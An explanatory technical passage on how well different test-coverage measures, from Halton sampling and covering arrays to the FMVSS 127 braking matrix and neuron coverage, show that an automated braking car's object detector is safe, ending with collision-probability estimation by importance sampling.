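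The guarantee is most useful against failures that depend on a single parameter. Suppose an engineer places 1,000 tests on a regular grid with ten values for each of three parameters. If distance runs from 30 to 60 m, the tests place cars at 31.5, 34.5, 37.5 m and so on. A detector that misses every car between 41 and 43 m would pass all 1,000 tests. The empty slab between two layers of the grid takes up a tenth of the space, so the discrepancy D is at least 0.1. The first 1,000 Halton points leave no gap wider than 0.4% of any one parameter's range, and about 67 of them would fall between 41 and 43 m.

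A slanted failure region can be much larger than D and still contain no test. With α = √2, 1,000 lattice points in two dimensions all lie on parallel slanted lines, and the band between two neighbouring lines can cover 3.4% of the square without containing a test. Random sampling would put about 34 of the 1,000 tests in a band of that size. The guarantee applies only to axis-aligned boxes, and the largest one that fits inside the band covers 0.07% of the square. A detector could fail in such a band if it missed cars of a particular brightness at each distance, and that brightness rose steadily with distance. This could happen if cars of that brightness blended into the road.

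Tests can also miss small failure regions. In the desert cube, a failure region spanning 4 m of distance and a tenth of the range in both lateral position and brightness has a volume of 0.0002, so a thousand evenly spread tests would put an average of 0.2 tests in it. A car at 15 m/s crosses those 4 m in about eight camera frames, which is enough to cause a collision if the system restarts its braking delay after every miss. Inception-v3's isolated failure, which the lattice tests happened to hit, may have been a region of this kind.

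Dreossi and colleagues write that Halton and lattice sampling "ensure an optimal coverage". This is a reasonable description of how evenly the points fill the space, since no known sequence has a discrepancy that shrinks at a fundamentally faster rate. It does not mean that the tests find every failure. The discrepancy depends only on the positions of the tests, so an engineer could calculate it before generating any pictures, and it would be the same for a perfect detector and a useless one. The researchers also suggest a coverage threshold as one possible point at which to stop testing, but a threshold on discrepancy would end the search after the same number of tests whatever the results.

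### The Halton rate in 3 and 14 dimensions

For the Halton sequence, mathematicians have proved that the discrepancy shrinks at least as fast as a constant multiplied by

(log m)ⁿ / m

where m is the number of tests, n is the number of dimensions and log is the natural logarithm. Without the constant, the expression gives about 0.33 for 1,000 tests in three dimensions. For random points the corresponding rate is roughly 1/√m, or 0.03. Taken literally, these numbers would mean that random points are ten times as even as Halton points, when the Halton points are usually the more even of the two. The formula describes what happens as m becomes very large. For 1,000 tests, it is better to calculate the discrepancy of the actual points, although an exact calculation quickly becomes slow as dimensions are added.

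In the 14 dimensions of the larger picture generator, the expression gives about 560 million for 1,000 tests. A discrepancy can never exceed 1, so this value is uninformative. The expression grows with each added test until there are about 1.2 million, and it falls below 1 only at about 3 × 10²⁴ tests. An engineer therefore cannot use it to claim that 1,000 or even a billion tests have covered such a space.

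### The covering radius and the Lipschitz argument

Discrepancy limits the size of empty boxes. To draw a conclusion about the detector at an untested point, an engineer needs to know how far away the nearest test is. The covering radius r is the greatest distance from any point in the space to its nearest test. In the example with three distances, r is 7.5 m, or 0.25 of the range.

Suppose each picture gets a score, such as the detector's confidence that the car is there, and passes if the score is at least c. Suppose also that the score never changes by more than L for each unit of distance in the space. Mathematicians call such a function Lipschitz with constant L. If every test passes with a margin of at least s, the argument goes as follows:

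1. Take any untested point u. Some test v is at most r away from it.
2. The score at v is at least c + s.
3. Between v and u, the score falls by at most L × r.
4. The score at u is therefore at least c + s − Lr, which is greater than c if Lr is less than s.

So if Lr < s, no point in the space fails. Unlike the result about boxes, this excludes failure regions of every size and shape.

The number of tests needed to rule out failures between them depends heavily on L, the limit on how fast the score can change, and on the number of dimensions, n. With L = 50, the score can fall from 1 to 0 when a parameter moves through 2% of its range, which is 4 m on the desert cube's distance scale. If every test passes with a margin of 0.3, then r, the largest distance from any point in the test space to the nearest test, has to be below 0.006. On a grid with k values per parameter, each in the middle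 of its cell, r is √n/(2k).

| Dimensions | Values per parameter | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 84 |
| 2 | 118 | 13,924 |
| 3 | 145 | About 3 million |
| 14 | 312 | About 10³⁵ |

Three million tests are feasible, since a detector that processes 100 pictures a second can run them in about eight and a half hours. In 14 dimensions, the argument requires too many tests to be practical, however they are arranged. Each test covers a ball of radius 0.006, and filling the space would take at least 2 × 10³¹ such balls even if none overlapped.

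A grid of 1,000 tests in three dimensions has a covering radius of 0.087. With the same margin, it rules out failures only if L is below about 3.5, which means the score takes at least 58 m of distance to fall from 1 to 0. An isolated failure surrounded by correct answers, like Inception-v3's, suggests that the scores of real networks can change much faster.

Nobody knows L, the maximum rate at which the score changes with the scene, for a real detector, and tests can only give a lower bound on it. If two tests 0.01 apart score 0.9 and 0.3, L is at least 60. Even if no such pair turns up, the score may still change abruptly between tests, which is what the engineer wanted to rule out. Engineers can calculate an upper bound on L from the network's weights, but it is usually far too large to be useful. It also applies to changes in pixels, so they would need a second bound on how fast the pixels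 change with the scene. Random sampling doesn't require L, but it only gives a statistical bound on how often the detector fails and can't rule out failures.

### Why neighbouring pictures can give different results

For the brakes alone, it is reasonable to assume that small changes have small effects. If the simple braking car's camera first reports an obstacle at 60 m, the car stops with 20 m to spare from 16 m/s, 15.4 m from 17 m/s and 10.5 m from 18 m/s. An engineer who tested only 16 and 18 m/s could safely estimate the margin at 17 m/s.

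The detector can add a jump to this smooth curve. Suppose the car travels at 17 m/s and stops with 15.4 m to spare in tests at brightness levels of 0.2 and 0.3. If the detector misses the obstacle throughout the approach at a brightness of 0.25, the car relies on its radar and hits the obstacle at 10.8 m/s. Brightness has no effect on the brakes, so the crash can't be predicted from the two stops.

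Most neural networks are continuous functions, so they have some finite L over a limited range of pictures. But the steps that turn the network's output into a list of objects can introduce jumps, for which no L is large enough. A detector usually proposes many overlapping boxes and deletes all but the most confident one in each group, so a tiny change in the picture can change which box it keeps. Pass criteria also create jumps. If a box counts as correct when its intersection over union is at least 0.5, a car detected with a confidence of 0.9 gets a score of 0.9 when the overlap is 0.501 and possibly 0 when it is 0.499. An engineer can remove this jump by using a continuous score, such as confidence multiplied by overlap.

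The generator may be discontinuous as well. A program that pastes cars into pictures may round their width to whole pixels. At 40 m, the width then stays the same over about a metre of distance before changing by a whole pixel. Many game engines replace a detailed model with a simpler one beyond a set distance. If that distance is 50 m, the car's appearance can change suddenly between 49.9 and 50.1 m.

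Some parameters have no neighbouring values, as nothing lies halfway between a forest background and a desert one. An engineer can apply the Lipschitz argument separately to each combination of background and car models, but passing every test in the forest then does not show how the detector performs in the desert.

Tests of complete vehicles rest on their own assumptions. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, identify two behind most test methods. Rationality means a system that passes a critical test also passes less critical ones. Determinacy means a system that completes a manoeuvre from one state would also complete it from every state along the way. They tested eight open autopilots and found that most lacked these properties. They conclude that testing can't currently provide strong enough guarantees for autopilots, and recommend designing autopilots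 to have both properties.

Their experiments concern how autopilots choose manoeuvres, but even the simple braking car can lack determinacy. It needs 40 m to stop from 16 m/s, so it passes a test that starts 41 m from the obstacle. Half a second into that run, it is 33 m away, still travelling at 16 m/s and about to brake. A new test that starts at that distance and speed ends in a collision, because the controller waits another half second before braking. The controller's timer differs between the two cases, so testers who describe a situation by distance and speed alone would wrongly count the second start as covered by the first run.

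A pass may also reveal nothing about the detector. Li and colleagues give the example of an autopilot that can drive through a green light without changing speed, so nobody can tell whether it drove well or ignored the light. In the braking example, the car stops in about 62% of the speed-distance chart even if the camera never reports anything. Tests there increase coverage of the chart without testing the camera. Coverage of the region of uncertainty would be more relevant to the detector, provided the region is correct.

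### Combinations of parameter values

For parameters with a short list of values, engineers often count combinations instead of measuring distances. A set of tests has full t-way coverage if every combination of values of every t parameters appears in at least one test, as in the covering arrays of Sim-ATAV. With t = 2, four tests are enough for three parameters with two values each:

| Test | Light | Road | Car ahead |
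|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | White |
| 2 | Day | Wet | Black |
| 3 | Night | Dry | Black |
| 4 | Night | Wet | White |

Any two columns contain all four possible pairs, so the 2-way coverage is 100%. But suppose the detector misses black cars at night on wet roads because the headlights' reflections hide them. Each pair of these conditions appears in a test (night and wet in test 4, night and black in test 3, wet and black in test 2), but no test combines all three, so the detector passes. The 3-way coverage of these four tests is only 50%.

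Covering arrays save the most tests when there are many parameters. With 14 parameters of ten values each, there are 9,100 pairs of values, and a single test covers 91 of them. Covering all pairs takes at least 100 tests, and covering all triples takes at least 1,000. Testing every full combination would take 100 trillion. Tuncali and colleagues use such an array only as the starting point for a search.

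The usual argument for 2-way coverage is that many faults in ordinary software depend on only one or two settings. For example, a program may crash when a certain printer is used with a certain paper size. There is less reason to expect this of an image detector, because colour, light, distance and background all affect the same pixels. Engineers also have to divide continuous parameters such as distance into ranges, and a single test at 35 m then counts as covering the whole range from 30 to 40 m.

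### Scenarios and operating domains

An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a manufacturer intends a system to work, such as dry motorways in daylight. Engineers divide this domain into bins by road type, weather, speed and so on, and usually report coverage as the percentage of bins that contain at least one test. Scenario coverage does the same for types of event, such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian crossing. Li and colleagues distinguish the static part of a scenario (the road layout and traffic pattern) from the dynamic part (the starting positions and movements). A set of tests can include every road layout but use only one speed on each.

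The coverage percentage depends on how the test space is divided into bins. The table shows the average percentage of the same space that 100 random tests cover when distance and brightness are the only parameters.

| Bins for distance × bins for brightness | Total bins | Bins with at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 9 | Almost 100% |
| 10 × 10 | 100 | 63% |
| 30 × 30 | 900 | 11% |
| 100 × 100 | 10,000 | 1% |

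The tests and the detector are the same in every row. A claim of "95% coverage" therefore means little without the list of bins and a reason to think that the detector behaves similarly throughout each bin. That reason is again the premise about neighbouring tests. Wider bins give a higher percentage but depend more on that premise.

Engineers also have to decide whether to weight all bins equally. Weighting each bin by how often drivers encounter its situation makes the coverage percentage more relevant to everyday driving, but rare and dangerous situations then hardly affect it. If the only empty bins are the 5% with pedestrians at night, 95% coverage is a poor summary of the testing.

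### The US braking standard as a coverage claim

The table summarises the detailed test matrix in FMVSS 127, the US standard for automatic emergency braking, from the online text of the regulation (eCFR, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*). In the tests with a vehicle ahead, the higher speeds apply when a machine also presses the brake pedal, imitating a driver who brakes too gently.

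| Target | Speed of the tested car | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicle | 10–80 km/h, or 70–100 km/h with the pedal pressed | Day |
| Vehicle moving at 20 km/h | 40–80 km/h, or 70–100 km/h with the pedal pressed | Day |
| Vehicle 12–40 m ahead that brakes at 0.3–0.5 g | 50 or 80 km/h, with or without the pedal pressed | Day |
| Adult crossing from the right | 10–60 km/h | Day, and night for one of two impact points |
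| Adult crossing from the left | 10–60 km/h | Day |
| Child stepping out from behind parked cars | 10–50 km/h | Day |
| Adult standing in the road | 10–55 km/h | Day and night |
| Adult walking along the road | 10–65 km/h | Day and night |

The car passes a test if it warns the driver, brakes and does not touch the target. The testers can choose any speed in a range, and any headway and deceleration in the test with a braking vehicle. A manufacturer therefore can't tune a car to a few known test points. US manufacturers certify their own cars, so they need reason to believe that a car would pass at every value. Running the braking-vehicle test in steps of 1 m of headway and 0.05 g of deceleration, at both speeds and with and without the brake pedal applied, would take 580 runs. Even then, the manufacturer would have to assume that the results don't change between the steps.

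Lower speeds are not always easier for a braking system, so testing only the highest speed can miss failures. The assumption that they are easier is called the rationality assumption. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) reports that some cars that performed well in high-speed tests did not brake automatically below 10 km/h. Partly for this reason, the standard doesn't require automatic braking below that speed.

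The matrix also shows that a test can cover many speeds at which the camera does not affect the result. In the test with a stopped vehicle, the simple braking car would pass from 10 to 49 km/h with its radar alone. From 49 to 72 km/h, the result depends on the camera. Above 72 km/h, the car crashes even with a perfect camera because it cannot stop within 60 m. Only a third of the range from 10 to 80 km/h therefore tests this car's detector.

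The matrix lacks full 2-way coverage because no test combines darkness with a vehicle, a child or a pedestrian from the left. The tests also omit dusk and most lit streets at night, which fall between the daylight condition (at least 2,000 lux) and the darkness condition (at most 0.2 lux). The equipment rules require the system to operate at up to 145 km/h for vehicles, but no test requires it to avoid a collision above 100 km/h.

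The tests exclude other conditions. The road is dry, straight and almost level, with no bridges overhead and nothing within 7.4 m of the car's path except the test objects. There is no rain or fog, and the car does not drive towards or away from a low sun. Fog and a low sun reduced detection most in the NIST stop-sign simulations. These exclusions make the tests repeatable. NHTSA describes the tests as idealised and accepts that real roads vary in ways a standard cannot test efficiently. A pass shows that the car meets a minimum under these conditions, but the matrix does not cover the range of roads on which people use the car.

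### Repeated runs and false activations

Repeated runs at the same point in the matrix can give different results. In NHTSA's 2023 research, one car avoided contact in only two of five runs of the test in which both vehicles travel at 80 km/h, 12 m apart, before the one ahead brakes. Another car avoided contact every time. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a manufacturers' group, pointed to NHTSA tests of three cars in which the start of braking varied by at least 0.15 seconds in time to collision, or 1.7 m of road at 40 km/h. The Lipschitz argument assumes that each point has one score, but results like these suggest that a real car has a range of scores at each point.

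Manufacturers asked NHTSA to accept criteria such as five passes in seven runs. A car that avoids contact 90% of the time would meet that criterion in 97% of attempts, but would complete all seven runs without contact in only 48%. NHTSA refused, and also refused to allow contact at up to 10 km/h. It estimated that allowing such contact in the pedestrian tests would lead to 2,192 additional minor injuries and one additional death a year.

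Needless braking gets much less coverage. The standard has two tests for it, both in daylight at 80 km/h. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those that cover roadworks, and in the other it drives between two parked cars. The system must not add 0.25 g or more to whatever braking the driver applies. NHTSA believes these are the most common situations in which false activations occur, but states that the two tests are not comprehensive. It relies on defect investigations and recalls for the rest. Manufacturers argue that the no-contact rule will make false activations more common because cars will have to brake earlier. NHTSA answers that they have provided no data to show this, and concedes there is too little data to say how often false activations happen.

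European tests use other pass criteria. UN Regulation 152 sets a maximum impact speed for its faster tests instead of requiring every car to stop in time. Euro NCAP, a consumer rating programme, awards points. A points total has the same weakness as a coverage percentage, because a car can score highly and still fail one dangerous combination every time. NHTSA notes that its own headway ranges and minimum test speed of 10 km/h match Euro NCAP's.

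### The standard's status in late 2026

FMVSS 127 is in force, but manufacturers do not have to comply yet. The deadline for most of them is 1 September 2029. NHTSA's November proposal would extend that deadline and move the one for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. The public has 60 days after publication to comment on the proposal, although the title of NHTSA's press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the change sound final. A manufacturers' lawsuit against the standard has been on hold since February 2025, according to National Law Review.

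NHTSA has changed its view of whether the fleet can pass. In 2024 it took test results from IIHS, a research institute funded by insurers, as evidence that 2029 was achievable. The share of tested cars that avoided a stationary vehicle at 70 km/h in every run had risen from 10% to 56% between the 2023 and 2024 model years. In the 2026 notice, which Land Line quotes, NHTSA worries that manufacturers may be unable to certify their cars in time to sell them. CollisionWeek reports that safety advocates call the delay unnecessary.

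The proposal would keep the main tests. It would clarify the test-speed tolerance, currently 1.6 km/h, and add a procedure to check that the system detects its own malfunctions. NHTSA is also asking for data on false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking.

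## What coverage of the network's neurons establishes

Engineers can calculate coverage of the scene parameters without running the detector. Another family of metrics measures what the test pictures activate inside the network. The idea is that tests which activate more of the network should reveal more of its errors.

A neural network consists of layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron combines outputs from the layer before it into one number and passes that number on. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t for at least one test:

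neuron coverage = |{n : out(n, x) > t for at least one test x}| / |N|

Here out(n, x) is the output of neuron n for picture x, and |N| is the number of neurons. (The formula printed in the paper requires every test to activate the neuron, but the text makes clear that one is enough.)

### Four neurons and three pictures

The table gives invented outputs for a layer of four neurons.

| Picture | A | B | C | D |
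|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car at 40 m, bright | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Car at 40 m, dark | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Empty road | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the bright picture activates A and C, so the coverage is 50%. The dark picture activates only A, so the coverage stays at 50%, even if the detector misses the car in it. The empty road activates B and raises the coverage to 75%. With a threshold of 0.25, the same three pictures would give a coverage of 100%, and with 0.75 only 25%.

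Li, Mao and colleagues measured this effect in ten image classifiers in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025). In the deepest one, with 54 layers, the same 10,000 test pictures gave 99.95% coverage at a threshold of 0.3 and 20% at 0.9. They conclude that coverage falls as networks get deeper. Their results support this for the larger networks at thresholds of 0.6 and above, but in the three smallest networks coverage rose with depth at every threshold.

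### Ranges and surprise

Some metrics compare the tests with the pictures used in training. Range-based metrics use each neuron's lowest and highest output during training. Surprise-based metrics compare the whole list of neuron outputs for a test picture with the lists for the training pictures, for example by measuring the distance to the nearest one. A picture is more surprising if this distance is greater. Surprise coverage divides the scale of surprise into buckets and counts the buckets that contain at least one test.

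Suppose each of the four neurons had outputs ranging from 0 to 0.8 during training. Suppose the three pictures have surprise values of 0.14, 0.26 and 0.45, on a scale from 0 to 0.5 divided into five equal buckets.

| Metric | What it counts | Result for the three pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.5 | Neurons with an output above the threshold | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Top-k neuron coverage, k = 1 | Neurons with the highest output in the layer for at least one picture | 2 of 4 (50%) |
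| K-multisection neuron coverage, k = 2 | Halves of each neuron's training range that contain an output | 7 of 8 (88%) |
| Neuron boundary coverage | Cases of a neuron going below or above its training range | 1 of 8 (13%) |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | Neurons with an output above their training range | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Surprise coverage | Buckets that contain a picture | 3 of 5 (60%) |

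In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) provide a tool for the first five metrics and for another, adapted from a coverage rule for ordinary software, that concerns how neurons in one layer affect a neuron in the next. They tried the tool on several small classifiers and on TaxiNet, the network that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline.

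### The analogy with code coverage

Programmers often measure which lines of a program their tests run. This measure is almost useless for a neural network, because the same few lines of code process every picture and what the network has learned is in the numbers that code uses. When Pei and colleagues ran ten random inputs through each of 15 networks, the inputs executed 100% of the code in every network. With the activation threshold set at 0.75, they activated at most 33% of the neurons, and under 4% in three networks that steer a car. Pei and colleagues therefore proposed measuring neuron coverage instead, which is the share of neurons that the tests activate.

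Code coverage is useful mainly for finding gaps. If no test runs a line of code, the tests can't have revealed an error in it. Neuron coverage doesn't identify gaps in the same way, because the network calculates every neuron for every picture, including those that stay below the threshold. In the example, neuron D never exceeds 0.5, but its output of 0.3 still goes to the next layer and may affect the answer.

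A line of code has a definite job that a test can check, although running the line once doesn't prove it correct. An activated neuron usually has no separate job to check. Pei and colleagues assume that each neuron tends to extract its own feature of the picture. As evidence, they compared pairs of handwritten digits in a network with 268 neurons. Each picture activated about 84 neurons. Two pictures of the same digit had 74 of these in common on average, and two pictures of different digits had 46. This shows that activation depends on what is in the picture, but not that activating a single neuron tests anything.

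In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) reply that neurons work together and that some respond to a mixture of things, such as cats, foxes and cars. Even if each neuron responded to its own feature, errors could depend on which neurons are on together. Four neurons can be on or off in 16 combinations, and the three pictures above produce only three of them.

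*DeepXplore* gives an example of the same problem. A network mistakes a face with a red nose for a car when its "nose" and "red" neurons are both active. A picture of an ordinary face would activate the "nose" neuron and a picture of a red car would activate the "red" neuron, so the two pictures would cover 100% of these neurons without revealing the error.

### Does higher coverage find more failures?

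*DeepXplore* is also the name of a tool that changes a picture until several networks trained for the same task disagree about it. The tool can also try to activate new neurons at the same time. Pei and colleagues ran it three times on 2,000 handwritten digits, with and without this second goal.

| Run | Coverage without the goal | Coverage with it | Disagreements without the goal | Disagreements with it |
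|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.4% | 70.6% | 871 | 776 |
| 2 | 66.7% | 67.8% | 789 | 680 |
| 3 | 68.9% | 70.2% | 734 | 658 |

Coverage rose slightly and the number of disagreements fell by about 12%. Pei and colleagues consider this worthwhile because the pictures became more diverse, and many failures may share a single cause. However, they measure diversity by how much the pixels differ from those in the original picture, and a larger difference doesn't necessarily expose a different fault.

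Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, conclude that the failures found by high-coverage tests are more likely to come from a deliberate search for adversarial pictures, which fool the network through small pixel changes, than from the high coverage. Many of these tests come from programs that run such a search. In a preliminary study, Li, Ma and colleagues found adversarial pictures throughout the finely divided space that the coverage metrics define, while natural pictures were very sparse there.

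Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the link on a larger scale. They generated 2,095 test sets of 100 pictures each for eight networks. Six of the networks classify digits or small photographs, and two steer a car. They used two standard algorithms for making adversarial pictures and added a reward for activating the neurons in a layer more evenly. They varied the size of the reward to get sets with different coverage but the same number of pictures. Keeping the number the same matters because adding pictures to a set can raise both its coverage and its count of failures, which would make the two look related.

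They then looked for a correlation between coverage and the share of pictures the network got wrong, for each combination of network, algorithm and threshold. Of the 64 correlations, two were strongly positive and 33 were negative. For the steering networks, the correlations ranged from −0.45 to 0.30. On average, the networks got 65% of the pictures wrong when the algorithms had no reward for coverage and 35% when the reward was largest.

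Part of this fall is probably due to the design, since an algorithm that has to activate more neurons has less freedom to look for errors. The experiment is strong evidence against using neuron coverage as a target when generating pictures, but weaker evidence about its value for comparing existing test sets. Harel-Canada and colleagues similarly warn against making the metric the objective, but do not call it useless.

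Raising coverage also made many pictures less natural and the network's predictions less varied. When the researchers raised coverage by about 40% on one set with equal numbers of each digit, the network classified 45% of the pictures as "8". They also found many driving scenes from *DeepXplore* and a similar tool that had turned completely white but kept their original steering labels, so errors on those pictures are not evidence of a fault that matters on a road.

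Coverage is also not well established as a guide to retraining. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes an earlier study in which researchers retrained networks on images generated by a coverage-driven tool. The networks' quality did not rise in line with coverage, and a standard adversarial algorithm was more effective than the tool.

### Defences and repairs

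In *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020) count combinations of output levels among the neurons that contribute most to the network's decisions, which partly answers the objection about combinations. They report that the metric was useful on several networks and datasets. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) also partly supports neuron coverage, concluding that metrics based on neurons and metrics based on other properties of the tests can complement each other.

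Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, accept that earlier metrics have little correlation with the quality of a test set. They propose replacing them with Neural Coverage, which has no threshold and measures how widely the outputs of each layer's neurons spread and how they vary together.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object that this number can fall when engineers add tests. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues avoid the fall by ignoring tests that don't raise the value, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. If 5 and −5 come first, the final value is 62.5. If 10 and −10 come first, it is 100. In experiments, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues found differences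 of up to 10.42% from order alone. The metric also has no maximum, so engineers can't use it to decide when they have tested enough.

A fixed maximum doesn't solve that problem either, because tests can reach it long before a car has been tested enough. With 12 starting pictures, *DeepXplore* reached 100% neuron coverage of each of three steering networks in about 10 to 12 seconds, not counting the fully connected layers, where some neurons are very hard to activate.

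Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 89 papers on these methods in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*. They say the methods assume that higher coverage is linked to finding more errors, and they list the correlation between coverage and the aims of testing as an open challenge.

### Object detectors

Pei, Harel-Canada, Li, Mao and their colleagues experimented on classifiers and steering networks, not object detectors. Guo and colleagues list how well coverage methods carry over to other tasks and models as another open question. The experiments are therefore only indirect evidence about a detector in a braking system.

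Detectors add a difficulty because the obstacle may occupy a tiny part of the picture. Most image networks apply the same filter at every position, and researchers disagree on whether to count each filter as one neuron or thousands. For the same steering network, Pei and colleagues count 1,560 neurons and Harel-Canada and colleagues count 82,669.

In a 1000 by 600 pixel image, a car 40 m away is about 39 pixels wide and 30 high, which is 0.2% of the image. If engineers count each filter once and average its output over the image, the car hardly affects the result. If they count every position separately, trees and buildings can activate most of the neurons while the detector misses the car. In either case, coverage could be nearly the same whether or not the detector reports the car.

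### Two test sets for the braking car

Neuron coverage also doesn't depend on where an error would be dangerous. We can compare two sets of 1,000 pictures for the simple braking car, whose radar detects vehicles within 30 m.

| | Varied set | Targeted set |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | Cars, trucks and buses less than 30 m away, in cities, forests and tunnels, by day and night | One grey car 30 to 60 m away on one desert road, at many positions and brightness levels |
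| Likely neuron coverage | High | Low, because the pictures are so alike |
| Pictures from the region of uncertainty | None | All, at suitable speeds |
| What a pass shows | The detector recognises large, close vehicles in many settings | The detector recognises this car on this road at the tested points, where an error could cause a crash |
| What a failure shows | An error that is harmless in this car, but may point to a weakness at longer range | An error to simulate, because it may cause a collision |

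Suppose the detector misses every vehicle narrower than 50 pixels. With the camera from the earlier example, a car 1.8 m wide is narrower than this beyond about 31 m. The detector can pass the whole varied set, because every vehicle in it is wider, but it fails on nearly all the targeted pictures. If the braking car starts at 15 m/s, 50 m from the obstacle, it brakes too late and hits the obstacle at about 6 m/s.

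Suppose instead the detector misses vehicles in tunnels at any distance. It passes the targeted set, which has no tunnels. The varied set reveals the error at close range, where the radar makes it harmless. An engineer could then add tunnels to the modification space and test the detector there at 30 to 60 m. Variety is useful here, but the engineer can get it by choosing different scenes, without counting neurons.

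### Unusual pictures and labelling

Range-based and surprise-based metrics can still help find pictures that differ from the training data. If a low sun pushes many neurons outside their training range, this suggests that the training set contained few such scenes. But the detector can be right about a picture that these metrics rate as unusual and wrong about one they rate as ordinary, so an engineer still has to check its output.

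People have to label real recordings by hand, and one hour of video at 30 frames a second contains 108,000 pictures. Engineers can calculate neuron coverage and surprise without labels, so they can use these measures to choose which pictures to label first. Guo and colleagues describe this selection as one of the two main uses of coverage, alongside generating new tests. Selection saves little labeling work for generated pictures, which already come with labels.

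To test whether selecting pictures by surprise score finds more detector errors, engineers could label 500 pictures selected this way and 500 chosen at random, then compare the number of errors in each group. For automatic braking, they should draw both groups from pictures with an obstacle 30 to 60 m away. Otherwise, the high-scoring pictures may be mostly strange ones in which the detector's output has no effect on the brakes.

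## Estimating the probability of a collision

Targeted tests can show that a car crashes in certain situations, but not how often drivers will meet those situations. The probability of a collision depends on both:

μ = the sum of p(x) over all situations x in which the car crashes

Here p(x) is the probability that a driver encounters situation x. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) calls p the "operational likelihood model".

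A count of counterexamples does not take p into account. In their 2018 retraining study, Dreossi and colleagues found between 96 and 329 failures of one detector in 10,000 pictures, depending on how they chose the pictures. A coverage figure does not depend on p either, because it weights regions by their volume in the test space, not by their frequency on the road. Suppose a detector misses cars stopped across the lane in thick fog, which make up 5% of the test space but one in 100,000 real approaches. It also misses cars in tunnels, which make up 0.1% of the space and one in 1,000 approaches. Ten thousand evenly spread tests would find about 500 failures in fog and 10 in tunnels, but on the road the detector would miss 100 times as many cars in tunnels as in fog.

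Estimating p is difficult. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, used 150 hours of drone recordings from German motorways and found that the distribution of speeds still changed considerably with every recording they added.

### What random tests allow

If tests are drawn independently at random from the distribution p, each has a probability μ of ending in a crash. If μ is 0.001, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 tests all pass, so passing all of them is only weak evidence that μ is below 0.001.

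To find out what N passes do support, engineers look for the μ at which N passes in a row would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − μ)^N = 0.05, which gives μ ≈ 3/N

A thousand tests without a failure give a 95% upper bound of 0.003 on the failure probability. Lowering the bound to 0.001 takes 3,000 tests without a failure.

The same rule applies to hours of driving. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) take 10⁻⁵ accidents per hour as the benchmark for an average human driver in Germany. Showing with 95% confidence that an automated car does no worse would take 300,000 hours without an accident, or 34 years of nonstop driving.

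### Why a search voids the bound

The bound assumes that every test has the same chance μ of finding a failure, and a search changes that chance. Suppose half of all driving takes place in bright light, but a surrogate wrongly predicts that the failures are in dark images, so the search runs 990 of its 1,000 tests on dark images. If all the tests pass, the formula gives a bound of 0.003. But the ten passes in bright light are compatible with a failure probability of up to 0.26 in bright light, or 0.13 over all driving.

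Repeated attempts invalidate the bound even when the tests are random. A detector with μ = 0.001 has a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 fresh tests. If engineers retrain it without improving it and run 3,000 fresh tests on each new version, the chance that at least one of 14 versions passes is about 51%.

### Importance weights

Engineers can still estimate μ from a search if they know the probability q(x) with which it chose each test. Importance sampling gives each test a weight

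w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

and estimates μ as the sum of the weights of the failed tests, divided by the number of all tests. In the following example, a tester draws half of 1,000 tests from low light, although only 2% of approaches on the road take place in low light.

| | Low light | Other light |
|---|---|---|
| Share of approaches on the road | 2% | 98% |
| Share of tests | 50% | 50% |
| Weight of each test | 0.04 | 1.96 |
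| Failures in 500 tests | 50 | 1 |
| Sum of the failures' weights | 2.00 | 1.96 |

The car failed 5.1% of the tests, but the estimated failure probability is 3.96/1,000, or about 0.4%. The single failure in other light adds almost as much to this estimate as the 50 failures in low light combined.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average over many repetitions, if q(x) is above zero for every failure that can occur on the road (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024, *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*). A tester who tested only in low light would estimate 0.2% and miss half of the risk. Some searches give no usable weights. Bayesian optimisation, for example, normally picks the most promising point with certainty, so every other point has a q of zero.

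### Replacing the camera with an error model

Estimating a small μ takes many simulated runs, and rendering images for all of them is slow. A perception error model makes the images unnecessary by replacing both the car's sensors and its perception software. *PEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a function that takes the true list of objects around the car and returns the list of objects the car would perceive, including errors.

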